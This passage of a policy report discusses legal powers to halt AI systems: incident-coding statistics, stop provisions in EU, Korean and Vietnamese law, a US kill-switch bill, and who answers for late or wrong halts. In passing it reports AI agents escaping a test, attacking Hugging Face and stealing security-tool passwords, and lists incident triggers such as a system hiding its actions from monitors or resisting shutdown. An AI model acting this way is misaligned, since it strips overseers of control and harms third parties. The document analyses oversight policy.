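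The pattern reverses for agents. Perez's data contain 35 incidents in which a stop for an autonomous system was possible but missing, and technology was the missing element in 30 of them. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the others involved vehicles or robots, so the data provide very little evidence about purchasing agents.

The true share of harmful AI systems that nobody stops could also be much lower than 80%. Perez did not count a withdrawal after the harm was over as a stop. In 2016, a security robot hit a child in a shopping mall and resumed its patrol. Perez counted the incident as unstopped, although the mall took its robots out of service within days. The database also tends to miss stops that worked quietly, because nobody reports them.

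The two language models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80% of cases, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, especially when most answers are "nothing". Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies a chance agreement of about 63%, and 0.32 for feasibility, which implies about 41%. Kappa can understate agreement when one answer dominates, but feasibility was clearly harder to judge. Perez has no agreement figure for whether the missing element was legal or technical. That result also depends on his decision to classify harms from deepfakes and similar content spread on platforms as legal gaps.

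Perez checked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. This shows that two models can make the same mistake, though the sample was too selective to give an error rate. He registered his procedure, under embargo, before applying it to all the incidents. But both models had already finished by then, and he had looked at their disagreements in 200 cases, so the registration protects the results less than it would have before any coding. He reports, however, that the main findings hold when he uses only the incidents on which the models agreed.

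### Stop powers in AI laws

Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments and found binding requirements on stopping in seven: the EU's AI Act, a California law, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean laws and a Vietnamese law. That share is misleadingly low, partly because thirteen of the 40 are American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make it seven of 28. Another five are company frameworks or voluntary commitments, which cannot contain binding law. The survey also leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, including DORA.

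The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to build in a stop button or similar procedure. The firm using the system must assign people who can operate the button, and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk. No public authority has the power to use the button. An amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

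If an AI system in the EU breaks the rules and presents a risk, the national authority can require its operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. The European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

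A purchasing agent for machine parts probably would not count as high-risk, so the Commission's power over the underlying model could matter more. But using that power would affect every user of the model, and it comes with no procedure for stopping only the faulty agents.

Under a 2020 emergency provision in Korean law, the head of any central government agency can require developers, providers and users of an intelligent information service to activate a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Thousands of unwanted purchase orders would not count as such harm. Those told to shut down must comply unless they have good cause not to. The minister responsible may recommend that companies build in the shutdown function, but the law doesn't oblige them to, so an agency could demand a shutdown that a company isn't equipped to carry out.

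Korea's newer AI law, in force since 22 January 2026, lets the science ministry order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation. The ministry plans to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths, human rights violations or national damage, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. The ministry has also put off administrative fines for at least a year.

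Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law in his survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also demand a suspension or recall.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no AI law that lets the government halt a running system. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill to change that. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists the bill as under deliberation, and Perez wrote in early October that Congress had enacted no such law.

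The text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a draft dated 13 July, applies to AI systems that used more than $100 million worth of computing power in development. The company must also earn at least $500 million a year from the system. It would have to be able to suspend a single account or pattern of use as well as shut down the whole system. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order either after an incident of one of these kinds:

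- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend
- unintended conduct kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, and tell users how the order might affect them. Disobeying could cost it up to $20 million a day. Officials writing the detailed rules would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as gradual measures such as slowing the system or moving dependent work to a backup. These requirements would be a considerable improvement on the letter Anthropic received in June.

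The bill's definition of an incident could cause trouble, however. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face break-in and the events behind the June suspension. But the draft excludes anything that happens during red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its flaws, or other structured testing. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they escaped, and Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak by testing the model. The government could argue that an attack on another company is no longer part of a test, but that argument would be harder to make about the jailbreak.

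The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The draft gives customers no similar right, sets no end date for an order and provides no compensation if the order was a mistake.

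An earlier example assumed that halting a model provider costs bystanders $2 million an hour. At that rate, a mistaken order that lasted the full five days would cost them $240 million.

### Who answers for a late or mistaken stop

Whoever decides on a halt can make two kinds of mistake, and each way of organising the decision distributes the blame differently.

| Who decides | Who answers for stopping too late | Who answers for stopping wrongly |
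|---|---|---|
| The provider, at its discretion | The provider, if injured people can prove it was at fault | The provider, as far as its contracts allow claims |
| A regulator, by order | The agency, mainly to politicians and the public | Often nobody pays, though a court can cancel the order |
| A court, before the halt | Whoever delayed asking for the order; the judge is normally immune | A private applicant, often from a deposit it paid; the US government need not pay one |
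| An automatic trigger, with later review | Whoever chose the threshold or failed to maintain the monitors | The same people, but only if the rules say so |

A provider can act faster than any other human decision-maker because it can see its own logs. But it loses revenue during a halt and may bear little of the harm from continuing, as with OpenAI's tests before the Hugging Face break-in. Outsiders would often struggle to prove that it should have stopped sooner.

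A regulator can take harm to outsiders into account, but it may act late. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019, European regulators followed the next day, and the American regulator acted on 13 March. The American order set no end date, but airlines knew that the aircraft's return depended on removing the danger. Each aircraft returned to service in the United States only after receiving specified repairs.

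The American moratorium on deepwater drilling in 2010 shows the risk of broad orders. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the order, criticising the department for treating every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The department withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect, so the ruling did not restart drilling. An appeals court later ruled that the department's action was not contempt. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, although Perez does not isolate how much of this the moratorium caused.

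Requiring a judge's approval first would prevent some bad orders, but it can take too long. If faulty agents do $1 million of damage an hour, waiting two days for a hearing costs $48 million. American law handles this trade-off differently for different regulators. A workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the site, and the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. The Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court first is not practicable.

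Automatic triggers remove the delay. Many chemical plants have sensors and valves that shut a process down when a measurement crosses a limit, and a loss of power or signal often has the same effect. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, by contrast, staff misread several alarms during a gas release that killed four workers. But an attacker can tamper with an automatic system. At a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, investigators found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers. A trigger for AI agents would have to run where the agents cannot alter it, especially since agents at OpenAI stole passwords for the company's security tools.

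No single decision-maker seems right for every halt. An automatic trigger works best for a provider's own tests and for individual agents, where a false alarm does little harm. For a halt that affects thousands of customers, the environmental regulator's emergency power is a better model, though its 60-day limit is too long. An official could order the halt at once, but the order would lapse unless a judge heard from both the customers and the provider and confirmed it within a few days.

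The government should also compensate customers when a court finds that an order was unjustified on the evidence available at the time. The prospect of compensation might make officials hesitate in a real emergency, but judging them only on that evidence would reduce the risk, and a cap would limit how much the government pays. Without compensation, an agency could mistakenly halt a model provider for five days and leave the losses to customers who had no part in the decision.
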